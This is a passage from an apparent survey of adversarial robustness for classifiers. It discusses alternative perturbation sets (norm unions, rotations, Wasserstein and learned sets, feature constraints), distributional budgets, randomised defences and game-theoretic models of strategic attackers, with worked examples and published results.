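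These results weaken the argument from separated classes. Yang and colleagues found no two training digits of different classes closer than 0.737 in ℓ∞, so there exists a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on that dataset at radius 0.3. But about a fifth of the automated images at that radius looked like a different digit to people, and such a classifier would get them wrong. The gaps between classes contain readable digits that are missing from the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that tidy datasets also contain features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this dataset and survives changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

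It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had networks that were robust at large radii. They expect the same problem to appear in other tasks once such networks exist, and point out that an ℓ2 change just large enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple is invisible when spread over the photograph as noise. The standard radii for photographs are much smaller, and measuring how often people misread attacked benchmark images at those radii requires separate experiments.

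### The price of a true label

The error-region definition handles all of these cases correctly, but it requires c(z), the true label of a point that the attacker has created. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects it for this reason, as "typically not measurable", and uses the fixed label instead. The reference definition has the same problem, since someone has to judge whether g(z) still equals g(x).

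People can supply some of these labels. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 images made with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, and the most common answer for each image became its training label. This is manageable because these invariance attacks don't depend on the network, so the same images can be used to train any network. Ordinary adversarial training needs new points whenever the network changes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a seven-step search produces 350,000 new points in each pass through the data.

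Suggala and colleagues suggest using a second network, trained on plenty of related data, as a stand-in for g. But if the same change to an input fools both networks, the true label appears to have changed and the attack isn't counted. This could happen a lot, because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Constructing one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example per class could classify every input correctly by finding the nearest example. They had more success with partial knowledge of which changes preserve the class. Adding rotated and shifted digits to training on ℓ∞ changes made networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended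 network did.

Diochnos and colleagues note that the fixed-label definition, which requires no judge, agrees with the error-region definition whenever the true label is constant across U(x). The perturbation set can therefore grow without new labels, but only by adding changes already known to preserve the class.

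## Other perturbation sets with the worst case kept

One response to the critics is to keep the supremum but replace the ball with another set. The definition of adversarial risk works with any U(x), so a defender who worries about rotated pictures can include them in the set. On this view, defenders were right to plan for the worst case but chose the wrong set of permitted changes. For each new set, they need a search that finds its worst point and a reason to believe that its points have the same label as x.

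### Unions of norm balls

The smallest departure from a single norm ball is to use the union of several. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the radii might be 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The union then contains both a shift of 0.03 in every value, which lies only in the ℓ∞ ball, and a change in a single value from 0 to 1, which lies only in the ℓ1 ball. Each radius must be small enough that no perturbation in its ball changes the image's correct label.

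Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, run one attack per ball on each training input and compare two ways of combining the results:

maximum loss = the largest of the worst-case losses in the separate balls

average loss = the mean of those worst-case losses

The maximum is the worst-case loss over the union of the three balls, so it matches the definition of adversarial risk. The average is never larger than the maximum. Suppose one network has worst-case losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5 in the three balls, and another has 1.2 in each. Training on the average favours the first network (1.0 against 1.2), while training on the maximum favours the second (1.2 against 2.5). An attacker who can choose the norm would do more damage to the first.

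A single network usually does worse against the union than separate networks do against their own attacks. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes and another against ℓ1 changes. The first kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, and the second kept 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. A third network, trained on whichever attack gave the higher loss on each image, kept 61.1% against the union, compared with the 66.2% they could have expected at best.

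Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh use the data of Tsipras and colleagues, which have one strong coordinate that usually equals the label and thousands of weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a small radius can reverse the means of all the weak coordinates, and an ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can flip the strong one. After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive input typically has a strong coordinate that points to + and weak ones that point to −. A negative input looks the same after the ℓ1 attack. A classifier gives both inputs the same answer and is wrong about one of them, so its error averaged over the two attacks is at least ½, no better than that of a classifier that ignores its input. Tramèr and Boneh caution that these data are much simpler than real images.

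In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) attribute part of the loss to running a separate attack for each norm, because each attack searches one ball without using the others' results. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, runs a single search. At each iteration it tries one step for each norm from the current point, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the projected point with the highest loss, so the chosen norm can change between iterations.

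The table gives their accuracies on 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 radii are the ones above, and the radii for handwritten digits are 0.3, 2 and 10.

| Training | Digits, untouched | Digits, union | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 15.6% |
| Maximum | 98.6% | 42.1% | 81.0% | 34.9% |
| Average | 99.1% | 34.9% | 84.6% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3% | 58.4% | 81.1% | 47.0% |

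Maximum training would optimise exactly the quantity in the union columns if its searches were perfect. But it did worse than average training on CIFAR-10, which suggests the optimisation was failing. It was also hard to tune on the digits, where only 10% of the settings tried gave more than 40%.

Tramèr and Boneh found a specific fault on the digits. Their networks learned filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them far enough to matter. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold, so a gradient search has nothing to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced the accuracy of the network trained on all three norms to about half. (Some of the "errors" may be correct answers, since the invariance attacks showed that an ℓ∞ change of 0.3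 can turn one digit into another.)

The conflict between norms persists in current work. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use several specialised sets of weights, called experts, with a router that picks one for each input. This lets an attacker try to steer an input to the expert that is weakest against the attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude any expert that does too badly under its worst norm. They report beating the best earlier method by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights, and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii.

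### Rotations and shifts

For rotations and shifts, U(x) is the set of images obtained by rotating x by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Most objects, such as cats, keep their label when rotated, but a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels, form a set with only three dimensions, so a computer can try a grid of values. In whole degrees and whole pixels, there are 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of each picture. Trying them all finds the exact worst case on the grid without relying on gradients, which can be misleading. For training, one can draw a few versions at random and keep the one with the highest loss.

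In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 95.7% of unmodified images correctly but only 5.9% under this attack. A network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ noise had 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either noise or rotations. Training on whichever of the two gave the higher loss for each image raised this to 65.7%.

### Moving brightness between pixels

Norms compare two images pixel by pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measure instead how far brightness has to travel. They scale the pixel values to add up to 1 and treat them as piles of mass. The distance between two images is the least total of mass times distance moved that turns one into the other. (Budgets on how far the whole data distribution can move use the same kind of distance for a different purpose.)

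Suppose a picture consists of a vertical line of ten equally bright pixels on black. Moving one of them sideways by one place shifts a tenth of the mass by one pixel, a transport distance of 0.1. This is the largest possible change in ℓ∞. Moving the whole line by one place gives a transport distance of 1, so a ball of radius 0.1 excludes even a one-pixel shift of the picture. It also excludes any change in overall brightness, because the total mass stays fixed. As with a norm ball, only the small radius keeps perturbations from changing the correct label.

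The search alternates gradient steps with projections back onto the ball, but each projection now requires solving a separate optimisation problem. For a 28-by-28 picture, a plan for how much mass moves from each pixel to every pixel has 784² = 614,656 entries. Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a small window around each pixel, and solve a smoothed version of the problem with a fast method called Sinkhorn iteration. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, with this search as the inner loop.

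### Sets built with neural networks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to define the set by appearance. They run both images through a neural network, collect the values inside several of its layers, scale them, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists. Writing h for the map from an image to its list,

U(x) = { z : ‖h(z) − h(x)‖ ≤ ε }

This set can include changes of colour or position that affect many pixels, as long as the internal values barely change. There is no simple formula for projecting onto the set, so the search either approximates the projection or adds a penalty for distances above ε. The defender trains on the images the search finds.

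The original label is correct for the whole set only if images with similar internal values look alike to people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports tests that give reason to doubt this. A network can also fail to respond to a change that alters an image's true class, as in the invariance attacks on handwritten digits, and the set would then include an image of a different class.

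Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the hand-written distance with data. They start from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change, such as one room under two kinds of lighting. From these they train a generator g, which takes an image x and a short list of numbers c and produces an altered image. The set is

U(x) = { g(x, c) : ‖c‖ ≤ ε }

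The attacker searches over c, which lies in an ordinary ball, so projected gradient search works again and the defender can train as before. Both pictures in a pair show the same room, so they share a label.

Any error in the generator becomes an error in the threat model. If g cannot produce hard shadows, U(x) contains none, and a proof of robustness over U(x) does not cover them. If g sometimes smears one object into another, the classifier trains on wrong labels. Held-out pairs help with the first problem, because they show how closely g can reproduce the second picture of each pair. The second problem is harder to detect, because there are no real photographs to compare with the faulty images.

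### Rules that link the features

Rules that link the features can exclude the impossible records in a norm ball. Suppose a loan application lists two monthly debts and their total, in thousands, as (3, 2, 5), and a classifier flags it as risky with the score

score = first debt + second debt − 0.5 × total − 1.9

The score is 0.6, and the applicant wants it below zero. If the applicant can ignore the rule that the total is the sum of the debts, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has ℓ2 length 0.4 and ends near (2.73, 1.73, 5.13). This change lowers the debts but raises the total, a mismatch that a clerk or a one-line program would catch. If the rule must hold, the smallest change has length 1.47 and ends at (2.4, 1.4, 3.8).

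In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around the application, the points that obey the rule form a flat slice with no volume. Even if the total may be wrong by 0.05 to allow for rounding, only about 9% of the ball qualifies. The records in the ball that escape the flag all break the exact rule, so the worst case over the ball counts an error that no applicant with that budget could cause. A set defined by the rule includes the record (2.4, 1.4, 3.8), which escapes the flag but lies well outside the ball.

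Such a record is possible under the rule, but the applicant may no longer be risky after paying off part of the debt, so the label needs a separate argument.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, turn this idea into a general attack. They write the rules as g(x) ≤ b, where each component of g is a differentiable function of the features. (An equality becomes two inequalities.) The attack looks for the smallest δ in ℓ2 such that x + δ obeys every rule and the classifier gets it wrong. It replaces these conditions with penalties, in a method known as the augmented Lagrangian:

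1. Start with δ = 0. Give each condition a multiplier, which charges in proportion to the violation, and a penalty weight, which charges for its square.
2. Change δ by a gradient step that lowers its squared length plus all the charges.
3. Raise the multipliers of violated conditions, and lower those of conditions that hold with room to spare.
4. Every few rounds, increase the penalty weights, and repeat from step 2 up to a set number of times.

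The squared penalties guide the search while the multiplier estimates are still poor. The multipliers let the search satisfy the constraints without enormous penalty weights, which would make the search unstable.

Nishad and colleagues compared this with projected gradient search, which ignores the rules, and with an evolutionary search that respects them. Each method had 300 iterations and an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 per perturbation. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier mislabelled the altered record and the record satisfied the rules.

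| Data | Projected gradient | Evolutionary search | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% |
| Medical-device traffic | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution plant | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% |

A defender who tested the loan classifier only with projected gradient search and discarded impossible records would have concluded that it was safe. The 45.2% figure is also too low, because with 625 iterations and a larger population of candidates, the evolutionary search succeeded on 69.4% of loan applications and the new method on 56.6%. Each iteration of the evolutionary search took about six times as long.

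With the budget, the perturbation set is the part of an ℓ2 ball that satisfies the rules. It excludes impossible records, but it also leaves out larger consistent changes that a real applicant might make. The attacker can also edit the features directly, which someone sending network traffic often cannot do.

For the two water plants, Nishad and colleagues learned the rules from data. They looked for weighted sums of the sensor readings that stay near zero in normal operation, and required the altered record to keep one such sum below its normal average plus one standard deviation. In the treatment plant, the sum averaged about 0.01 on normal test records and 0.17 on anomalous ones, so it does help tell them apart. But a record can meet the limit on one combined sum while breaking several of the physical relations behind it, and an engineer's checks might catch some of the attacks counted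 as successes in the table.

They also computed a single δ to apply to every record, which succeeded on 75.4% of test records for medical-device traffic. The starting records were normal, so success meant raising a false alarm, whereas an intruder usually wants malicious traffic to be classified as normal.

Nishad and colleagues did not train a defence. The natural way to train one would be to use their attack as the inner loop of adversarial training, but the search for each example would take much longer.

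For programs, a defender can instead list edits that preserve behaviour, such as adding bytes that the program never executes, and let U(x) contain every combination of them. The label stays correct because no edit changes what the program does. Twenty optional edits give about a million combinations, so the search for the worst case usually has to sample combinations or add edits one at a time.

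### A general measure of the size of a change

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, asks how little a measure of change has to satisfy for a theory of robustness to work. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It replaces the norm with a gauge p(z₁, z₂), the size of the change from z₁ to z₂, which is never negative and satisfies

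p(z, z) = 0 and p(z₀, z₂) ≤ p(z₀, z₁) + p(z₁, z₂)

The second condition is the triangle inequality, which means that an attacker cannot reduce the total measured size of a change by splitting it into stages. Squared distance violates it, since a move of 2 counts as 4 in one step but only 2 in two steps of 1.

A gauge need not be symmetric. For a spam message represented by its word counts, adding a word might count as a change of size 1 and removing one as a change of size 5, because the spammer needs the sales pitch. With a limit of 5, the set contains messages with up to five words added or one word removed. No norm can express this, because a norm gives a change and its reverse the same size.

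Huang also specifies which paths an attacker may follow from x. The "escape energy" of x is the smallest gauge from x to a point where an allowed path first meets the decision boundary. If p is a norm and every path is allowed, this is the ordinary distance to the boundary, which has an exact formula in the linear case. The probability that the escape energy is at most δ is the share of inputs that an attacker with budget δ can move to the boundary.

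This definition depends only on whether the classifier's output changes, not on the true label, so the gauge doesn't determine which changes to an input preserve its class. Huang also assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth surface and that the escape energy varies continuously. These assumptions suit images better than text. He describes the theory's scope as structural, not algorithmic, and it includes no general method for finding the worst point or training a classifier.

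### Changes missing from the list

All of these sets require the defender to write down the attacker's options in advance or collect examples of them. An attacker can look for changes the defender left out, including combinations of listed ones. For example, a union of noise and rotations contains pictures with full-strength noise and pictures turned by 30 degrees, but not a picture turned by 15 degrees with half-strength noise.

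Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on networks trained on the maximum. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the union of noise and rotations to 56.0% against mixtures of them, and on handwritten digits it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing these two kinds of noise doesn't lower a linear classifier's accuracy at all, because half of one perturbation plus half of the other changes the score by the average of their separate effects, which cannot exceed the larger one. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because they don't add up in this way.

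Adding mixtures to the set closes that gap, but it makes the worst point harder to find. Even without mixtures, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that maximum training over three norm balls takes nearly three times as much computation as training on one. Picking one norm at random for each batch takes no more computation than ordinary adversarial training, but each batch trains the network against only one kind of attack.

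Training against one kind of attack can also reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which change properties such as colour. Training an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on most of the semantic attacks tended to lower its robustness in ℓp norms. A defender who adds a new kind of attack to the set may therefore lose some existing protection, and has to judge which attacks are likely enough to justify that loss.

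## Budgets spread over the whole data distribution

Every perturbation set described so far limits the attacker separately at each input, so changing one input doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change the others. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Randomization matters* with a self-driving car. The norm-ball attacker can alter every image the camera may receive on any trip, which they call "highly unrealistic". An alternative is to give the attacker one budget for the whole data distribution, so that moving one input further leaves less for the others.

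The usual framework for this is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of relying on a single data distribution P, the learner considers a set of distributions Q close to P and chooses f to minimise

sup over Q in the set of E_Q[ loss(f(x), y) ]

where E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from Q. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance that Wong and colleagues used for images, applied here to the whole data distribution. The set need not describe an attacker at all. It can also allow for the fact that the learner knows P only from a sample, or that future data may differ from past data.

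### The norm ball as a limit on the distribution

The norm-ball problem is a case of distributionally robust optimisation. Suppose the attacker may choose any distribution Q obtained from P by moving inputs at most ε without changing their labels. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove that the highest expected loss over all such Q equals the adversarial risk at radius ε. Moving each x to the worst point in its ball produces one such Q, so the highest expected loss is at least the adversarial risk. It can't be higher, because every allowed Q moves each x to points in its own ball, where the loss never exceeds the supremum. The full proof requires a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition.

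They write the limit as a transport cost that is 0 for a move of up to ε and infinite for a longer move or a change of label. The size of the budget then makes no difference, because allowed moves add nothing to the total cost and any others would exceed every finite budget.

Pydi and Jog express the same result with the ∞-Wasserstein distance W_∞(P, Q). This is the smallest r for which P can be turned into Q without moving any input further than r (ignoring a set of probability zero). With labels held fixed,

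adversarial risk at radius ε = sup over Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ loss(f(x), y) ]

So the norm-ball attacker also has a budget for the distribution, but it applies to the longest move and not to the total.

### Average budgets

Limiting the average distance that inputs are moved, instead of the longest distance, relaxes the constraint on the attacker. Suppose a classifier gets four equally likely inputs right, and they lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 from its decision boundary. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.3 can flip the classifier's output on the two nearest, so the adversarial risk is 50%.

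An attacker with an average budget of 0.3 per input has a total of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for four inputs. Flipping the three nearest inputs uses 0.9, which leaves 0.3, a third of the 0.9 needed to flip the fourth. If each input stands for a quarter of a large population, the attacker can flip a third of the last quarter, so the risk is (3 + ⅓)/4, or about 83%.

The p-Wasserstein distances fall between these two cases. They average the p-th power of the distance moved and take the p-th root. A higher p gives long moves more weight. The table shows the same four inputs under a limit of 0.3.

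| What the limit of 0.3 applies to | Share flipped |
|---|---|
| Average distance (p = 1) | 83% |
| Root mean square distance (p = 2) | 72% |
| p = 4 | 56% |
| p = 10 | 50.1% |
| Longest distance (p = ∞) | 50% |

Every attack within the radius also fits the average budget of the same size, so a classifier with low risk under the average budget also has low adversarial risk. The converse does not hold, and the gap between the two risks can be large. Meunier and colleagues point out that earlier work on adversarial examples used average budgets, which do not match the usual problem.

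An average budget also has no direct security meaning, because attackers don't share a budget. One spammer can't make larger changes because another makes smaller ones. If only 1% of inputs come from attackers, an average budget of 0.3 lets each of those inputs move by 30. The guarantee covers the average loss over the whole distribution, so it doesn't certify any particular input. Moves that large also undermine the fixed-label convention.

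A budget spread over the whole data distribution makes more sense when one attacker's resources cover all the changes, as in a single spam campaign, or when the concern is data drift. Even then, whoever sets the budget has to convert the attacker's money or time into an average distance.

### Charging for distance

Optimising under a shared budget is awkward, because what the attacker can do to one input depends on what they spend on the rest. A standard remedy is to charge for distance instead. Let c(x, z) be the cost of moving x to z, B the average budget, and γ ≥ 0 a price per unit of cost. For every attack within the budget,

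average loss ≤ γB + E[ sup over z of { loss(f(z), y) − γ c(x, z) } ]

This bound holds because the attacker's average loss minus the average penalty cannot exceed the expectation on the right, and the average penalty is at most γB. With γ fixed, the search can again be done separately for each input.

In the four-point example, let the penalty γ be 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 per unit of distance. Flipping an input gains the attacker 1 minus 1.11 times its distance, so the net gains are 0.89, 0.78, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.5. Adding γB = 0.33 gives 0.83, the risk found above. At this penalty, the attacker is indifferent about flipping the fourth input, which the budget only partly covers. Other values of γ give valid but looser bounds.

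Sinha and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), base a training method on this penalty. It alternates between finding the worst penalised perturbations of the training data and updating the classifier on them. For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues prove that the method achieves "moderate levels of robustness" with little more computation or data than ordinary training.

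A smooth loss can make the attacker's search easy. Suppose the penalty is γ times the squared distance an input moves, and the loss, as a function of the input, never curves upwards by more than L. Subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of 2γ, so if 2γ is greater than L, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent finds the true worst point. But a γ this large also limits how far the attacker moves each input. If the loss rises by at most G per unit of distance, the limit is G/(2γ). With L = 4 and G = 1, γ must exceed 2, so every input moves less than 0.25.

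With a lower penalty, the penalised loss may have many peaks, and the search is again a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the highest one. The 0/1 loss never meets the smoothness condition because it jumps at the decision boundary, and networks built from piecewise linear units generally fail it because their slope changes abruptly.

### A distribution of perturbations for each input

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) also turn adversarial training into a problem about distributions, but they still limit the perturbation of each input separately. Their attacker chooses a distribution over the allowed perturbations of each input instead of one worst perturbation, and the learner minimises the expected loss under that distribution. The expected loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities, so the attacker's maximisation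 problem is linear even when the loss has many peaks as a function of the input.

They derive a formula for the attacker's distribution. Its density at a perturbation δ is

max(0, loss at δ − μ) / γ

where μ is a threshold and γ (here not a price) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the ball has three regions of equal volume, with losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. A threshold of 0.6 gives them probabilities of 0, 25% and 75%, for an average loss of 1.6. With a threshold of zero, the probabilities are proportional to the losses and the average falls to 1.43. As the threshold approaches 1.8, all the probability moves to the worst region. The average therefore reaches the worst-case loss only in that limit, unless the attacker's distribution already lies entirely on worst points.

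In practice, Robey and colleagues set the threshold to zero, because the right value is unknown and sampling from a sharply truncated distribution is hard. Their sampler is the usual projected gradient search with random noise added to each gradient. They also cap the ordinary loss, raising its weight during training when the loss exceeds the cap and lowering it when the loss is below.

On CIFAR-10 in 2021, one of their networks had 85.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 50.1% under a 20-step attack with radius 8/255. Standard adversarial training gave 83.8% and 48.1%. The best networks in the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues reach about 68% at the same radius against a stronger set of attacks. The reformulation may improve optimisation, but it doesn't change which inputs the attacker can submit.

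### When each attack has a price

In *Randomization matters*, the attacker has both a radius and a cost. The attacker maximises

adversarial error − λ × penalty

with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs moved, which stands in for a limit on queries, or the average distance moved. With either one, the attacker leaves an input alone if no move within the radius can make the classifier err on it.

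This changes the game between attacker and defender. A pure Nash equilibrium pairs one classifier with one attack so that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, the attack that shifts both curves towards the centre and the classifier that splits them at 0 form a pure equilibrium when moves carry no penalty. Pydi and Jog prove that this standard game, with two classes and the 0/1 loss, always has a pure equilibrium if the defender can use any measurable decision region.

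That attack includes pointless moves, such as shifting a + input from 3 to 2.5, where the classifier still gets it right. Now suppose each move carries a penalty of 0.3. The attacker moves only the + inputs between 0 and 0.5, to the negative side, and the − inputs between −0.5 and 0, to the positive side. Only − inputs now lie between 0 and 0.5, and only + inputs between −0.5 and 0, so the defender's best reply is to swap its answers in those two ranges. The old attack then fails, and the attacker needs a new one. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove that with either penalty, no pair of attacker and defender choices is stable when data can occur anywhere in the input space.

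They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. This is consistent with the results that a best classifier exists, since a defender who must move first may still have a best choice. It also means that the order of play matters. An attack designed in advance to work against any classifier does strictly worse than one tailored to the classifier in use.

The defender can respond by randomising. Let h₁ be the split at 0 and h₂ the best reply just described. For each input, the defender uses h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds 20% of the time, which is too low to justify a penalty of 0.3. An attack that fools only h₁ is still worth making, but it fails 20% of the time.

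| | Split at 0 | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Error when each move costs 0.3 | 30.9% | 26.0% |
| The same, minus the attacker's costs | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Error when moves are free | 30.9% | 31.7% |

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove that such a mixture always beats the single classifier it starts from if the weight on h₁ is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ. Their measure is error minus the attacker's penalty for moving points, although an operator normally cares only about the errors. The size of the penalty matters, since in the last row, where moves carry no penalty, the mixture is slightly worse than the split.

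In 2020, they reported that a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, against 42% for one adversarially trained network. The mixture used its first network with probability 0.8. If that network was as robust as the single one, an attacker who ignored the second network would leave an expected accuracy of at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. The reported 55% is higher, which suggests that their attack on the mixture missed better perturbations. They say that the method has no guarantee and that better attacks always exist.

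### Randomising on both sides

Meunier and colleagues return to the setting where the attacker can move each point anywhere within a fixed radius without penalty, and they let both the attacker and the classifier randomise. Randomising doesn't help the attacker against a fixed classifier, because the average loss over points in the ball cannot exceed the loss at the worst point. It can help when the attacker has to commit to a strategy before the classifier is chosen.

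They prove that the lowest risk a randomising defender can guarantee, to within any margin, equals the highest risk a randomising attacker can force, so neither side gains by moving second. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach one, so in general the theorem gives approximate equilibria. Exact equilibria exist under further conditions, for example when the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

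Their motivating example has − inputs at 0 and + inputs split equally between −1 and 1. The two classes are equally likely, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs + only below −½, and the other only above ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. Suppose the defender instead picks one of the two at random with equal probability. Only the first classifier misclassifies a − input moved to −1, and only the second misclassifies one moved to 1, so either attack succeeds half the time. The + inputs can all move to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. The mixture's risk is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, lower than either classifier's risk of 1. If the attacker also moves − inputs to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the defender can't lower the risk by picking one classifier more often than the other.

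But a classifier that always answers + has a risk of only ½, so the mixture does better only because the example excludes constant classifiers. The same problem affects their simulation, which drew − inputs from a bell curve centred at (0, 0) and + inputs from two centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A mixture of ten randomly generated linear classifiers beat the best single one at radii above 2. But at radii of 1.5 or more, an attacker can move each − input and a matching + input to their midpoint, so no classifier or mixture can have a risk below the ½ that a constant answer achieves.

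These examples agree with Pydi and Jog's theorem that a mixture cannot beat the best single classifier when there are two classes, the loss is 0/1, the attacker's moves carry no penalty, and the defender can use any decision region. A mixture can help when the available classifiers are limited, as with networks of a fixed size, or when attacks are penalised. Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when randomisation is necessary, and Pydi and Jog say it is unclear how their equilibrium result extends beyond two classes.

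Meunier and colleagues give a way to learn the weights for a mixture of finitely many classifiers. Each round attacks the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shifts weight away from those with high losses. With ten classifiers, the 0/1 loss and a perfect attack search, 4,000 rounds are enough to bring the risk on the training sample within 0.1 of the best mixture's. But a perfect attack search is usually computationally intractable.

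They also trained mixtures of neural networks on CIFAR-10 and reported that the mixtures outperformed standard adversarial training by just over one percentage point. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks took about twelve times as long. They considered the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions.

### What the attacker can see

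All these results assume that the attacker knows the classifier's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. In their 2021 work on randomised classifiers, Pinot and colleagues build this assumption into the definition. For each input, the attacker picks the perturbation with the highest expected error before the classifier draws its answer.

They prove a bound for a classifier that adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input and answers once. Unlike in the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues, there is no majority vote. Against ℓ2 changes of up to ε,

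adversarial risk − ordinary risk ≤ 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

With ε = σ = 0.25, the gap is at most 0.38. More noise tightens the bound but tends to raise the ordinary risk, which here includes the errors the noise causes.

If the attacker sees which classifier was drawn before attacking, they can tailor the attack to it. The mixture's risk is then the weighted average of its members' adversarial risks, which is never lower than the best member's risk. In the bell-curve example with a penalty of 0.3, the mixture's error rises from 26.0% to 34.7%, which is worse than using the split at 0 alone.

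Hiding the defender's random draw may not be enough if the attacker can try again. Suppose an attack works half the time and the defender makes a fresh draw for each submission. An attacker who submits the same input five times then has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Fixing the draw for each input stops repetition from helping, but an attacker who can test small variations may still find one that works.

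## Attackers with goals and costs of their own

Even when they penalise attackers for each move, the models so far assume that attackers want the classifier to err as much as possible. Real attackers usually want something more specific. According to Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Brückner and Scheffer argued in 2011 that it is often too pessimistic to treat the attacker's gain as the learner's loss. Their example is a fraudster whose aim of profiting from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of an email filter's aim of sorting mail correctly. Both sides can even gain, as when a good college admits a good student, an example given in *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015).

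Models of this kind specify what an attacker gains from each answer and what each change to the input costs them. These gains and costs determine how far the attacker moves an input, so the designer doesn't fix a radius in advance.

### The learner moves first

Brückner and Scheffer's model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other observes it and responds. The learner publishes a classifier with weights w. The attacker holds a set of records X and changes them to minimise a loss of their own, f(w, X), which is low when the classifier gives the answers they want. Let S(w) be the set of best responses, meaning every X that makes f(w, X) as low as possible. The learner's loss F(w, X) covers the attacker's records and also some ordinary data that nobody changes. The learner then solves a bilevel problem:

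minimise over w the maximum of F(w, X) over X in S(w)

The maximum matters only when several responses suit the attacker equally well. The learner then assumes the most harmful one, which is why the literature calls this version pessimistic.

Brückner and Scheffer ruled out ties by adding to the attacker's loss a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved. If the original loss is convex, the sum has a single minimum, so the attacker has exactly one best response.

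Suppose a filter flags messages with a positive score s, and a spammer changes each message to minimise log(1 + eˢ) plus 0.1 times the squared change in the score. No single radius describes this spammer, because the size of the change depends on the starting score. A message that starts at 2 moves by 2.2 and gets through. One that starts at 6 moves by 4.3 and stops at 1.7, where the filter still flags it, because moving further would add more to the second term than it would take off the first. One that starts at −3 moves by only 0.2.

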